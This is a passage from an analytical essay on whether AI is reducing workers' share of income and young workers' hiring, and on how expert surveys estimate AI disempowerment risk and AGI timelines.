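| What the measure counts | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay, out of all income | 50/100 | 50% |
| The same, plus self-employed people's work | 55/100 | 55% |
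| The same, leaving taxes out of the total | 55/93 | 59% |
| The same, also leaving out wear and tear | 55/77 | 71% |

Anyone who compared an old figure of 59 per cent with a new one of 50 per cent would report a large fall even though nothing in the economy had changed.

Changes over time within one measure are more reliable. The main official series, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The share peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor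 share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

The fall in workers' share is therefore real, but most of it came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The official share has dropped by only about a fifth of a percentage point a year since 1960, and at that rate it would take some 260 years to reach zero. This is not evidence against Restrepo's prediction of a vanishing labour share, which concerns a much later stage of automation.

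### How much of the fall is due to AI

In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that the labour share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. In most cycles before 2000, the share rose during a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later, and its path since 2019 looks similar so far.

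They also checked whether output had moved towards industries that spend less on staff, such as from hospitals to factories. It had not, and the whole fall between 2019 and 2024 came from changes within industries. This pattern is not a sign of AI either, because the falls of 1999–2004 and 2007–2012 also came from within industries, long before generative AI. AI could still have caused the latest changes by replacing workers in every industry at once.

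Garga and Olivei compare industries and find that technological change explains some of the decline since the pandemic. They find less evidence that firms simply gained more market power, though new technology may have given some firms that power. Technological change includes much more than AI, so AI may have contributed to the decline, but their result doesn't show that it did.

The economist Joel Prakken doubts that labour's share of income has fallen recently. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he argues that a falling share would be the surest sign that companies were adopting AI agents, because agents can replace some workers almost completely and are quickly getting cheaper. But when he adjusts the official figures to exclude taxes on production and imports, which have grown with the recent surge in US customs duties, he finds no decline between ChatGPT's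 release and early 2026.

The correction matters because neither workers nor owners receive the duties. Suppose taxes take 7 per cent of income and workers get 55 per cent, which is 59 per cent of what remains after taxes. If taxes rise to 10 per cent and workers still get 59 per cent of the remainder, the official share falls to about 53 per cent, although workers and owners divide their income as before. Prakken's result does not contradict Garga and Olivei's, because the decline they study began before ChatGPT. His data stop just before the official share reached its record low, and he acknowledges that national totals may hide early effects in some industries.

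Part of the longer decline comes from how people report their income. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the fall since 2000 is pay that business owners now take as profit for tax reasons. A doctor who owns her practice may do the same work for the same money, but more of that money now appears in the statistics as income from capital.

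Higher productivity is not clear evidence of AI's effect either. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent gains predate AI.

AI could also lower the labour share without replacing workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories, which employs many more people for the same money. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. If he is right, AI could be causing some of the fall in the labour share, and that part could still reverse when the building boom ends. A fall caused by machines replacing people would be much harder to reverse.

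### Young workers and AI

Employment records are more detailed than national income figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compares employment in the most and least exposed.

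They found no sign that AI had caused widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

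The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Beginners often do routine work that is easy to check, so AI may replace them more readily than experienced colleagues. If so, companies are losing the people who would later have learned enough to check AI's work, as Catalini and colleagues fear.

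Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap also shrinks after they adjust for the education each occupation requires. It is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

They also give reasons to suspect AI. The gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. By late 2022 the exposed occupations had roughly returned to their relative position before the pandemic, so the later decline was not just the end of a hiring boom. Adjusting for education may hide part of AI's effect, because language models are good at tasks that use the kind of written knowledge people learn at university.

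SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total employment.

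Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else, such as a weak economy, was at least partly responsible. That explanation fits the American data less well, because employment grew among young Americans in less exposed jobs.

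### What the data can attribute to AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. A large effect on firms that use AI could therefore be hard to see in national totals. If those firms employed a quarter of all workers and cut their staff by 4 per cent, national employment would fall by only 1 per cent, which a normal year's growth could hide.

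Each kind of study leaves room for explanations other than AI.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share over time | Whether workers are losing income relative to owners | Recessions, taxes, market power and other technology |
| Jobs ranked by exposure to AI | Whether exposed jobs do worse than others | Anything else that affects the same jobs, such as interest rates |
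| Firms with and without AI | Whether firms that adopt AI hire differently | Growing or struggling firms may be more likely to adopt it |
| Surveys of employers | What managers say they did because of AI | Managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway |

Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that layoffs have remained uncommon as firms respond to AI. The most common response has been to retrain existing staff. Some firms have hired fewer people because of AI, while others have hired people to help them use it.

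Even a perfect study of AI's effect on jobs so far would not show whether people were becoming irrelevant. A junior programmer might be unable to find work in 2026 because AI writes the code she would have written. If she then retrained for an occupation that needs people and spent 30 years in it, her job loss would have been ordinary automation. But AI might become able to do the new job before she finished her course, and then the one after that, which would be the start of economic irrelevance. The employment figures for 2026 would be the same in both cases.

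Healthy wages would not rule out irrelevance either, since in Korinek and Suh's example wages rise before they collapse. Employment data are therefore weak evidence either way, whether they show steady employment or a fall in entry-level hiring. A better test would be to follow displaced workers for years and measure how long AI takes to learn the jobs they move into. If that time kept shrinking across many occupations, ordinary automation would become a much less convincing explanation.

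Labour statistics can also fail to show any loss of influence. If a country paid every adult to approve AI decisions that nobody read, it would have full employment and a high labour share, but its people would control very little. It might be useful to track consumer spending as a share of output as well. A long fall in that share, as more output went to machines and data centres, would be a more direct warning than a fall in wages alone.

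### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

The statistics describe only the present, so people often turn to surveys of experts to judge the long-run danger. The best known is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. Its results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, responded.

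Researchers asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5 per cent. A different group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The first figure should have been higher, since losing control is only one way in which AI could cause such an outcome. No individual researcher was inconsistent, but the result suggests that the wording affected the answers as much as settled beliefs did.

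The survey cannot separate extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies and no chance of permanent powerlessness would give the same answer, 5 per cent, as one who thinks the reverse. The results also can't show how likely researchers consider a comfortable kind of irrelevance. The question covered only disempowerment that was "similarly" severe, so someone who thought comfortable irrelevance almost certain, but much less bad than extinction, should have left it out.

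Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the risk of extinction alone, defined to include a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) put it at 0.38 per cent. Subtracting 3 from 5 does not give the chance of disempowerment, because different people answered different questions about different periods.

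A survey could collect separate guesses about extinction and irrelevance by asking each person to divide 100 per cent between four futures: people are extinct, permanently powerless, powerless but with a realistic way to regain control, or still in control. It could then ask whether people would live well in the two powerless futures.

### When AI might outperform every office worker

A more recent survey asked when AI will be able to do most desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as a person doing the same work.

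The median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. Each group gave that assumption a median probability of 80 per cent. On the same assumption, experts put the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the experts' overall chance passes 50 per cent some years after 2050.

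None of these dates is a forecast of when humans would become irrelevant. AGI as the survey defines it need not be able to wire a house or lift a patient. An employer might also keep its accountants if AI did their work better but cost five times as much. But people could lose influence before AI met this definition, because a company might let AI make its most important decisions long before AI could do every office job.

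The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel to forecast whether more than half of its own members would agree that AGI existed. A system might begin to transform work years before members agreed that it qualified. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it had to revise its account of an earlier, similarly framed question after readers pointed out an error.

Small differences in wording can move forecast dates by decades. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by any real difference between the questions.

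Recent progress suggests that the panel's dates may be too late. The institute also asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not establish an 80 per cent success rate on METR's test, but it suggests that the 2030 forecast is too late.

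Progress in software does not show that other office work will follow at the same speed, because programs are unusually easy to check. Forecasters also tend to follow the latest news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that, among the people it tracks who publish AGI predictions, most who changed their dates in 2025 made them later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 made them earlier. If a few months of news can reverse the direction of these changes, the predicted dates depend heavily on when the forecasts are made.

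The spread of the panel's answers is therefore more useful than the median. If a government treated 2050 as its deadline for protecting its citizens' influence, then by the experts' figures there would be about a one in five chance that AGI arrived more than ten years before the government was ready.
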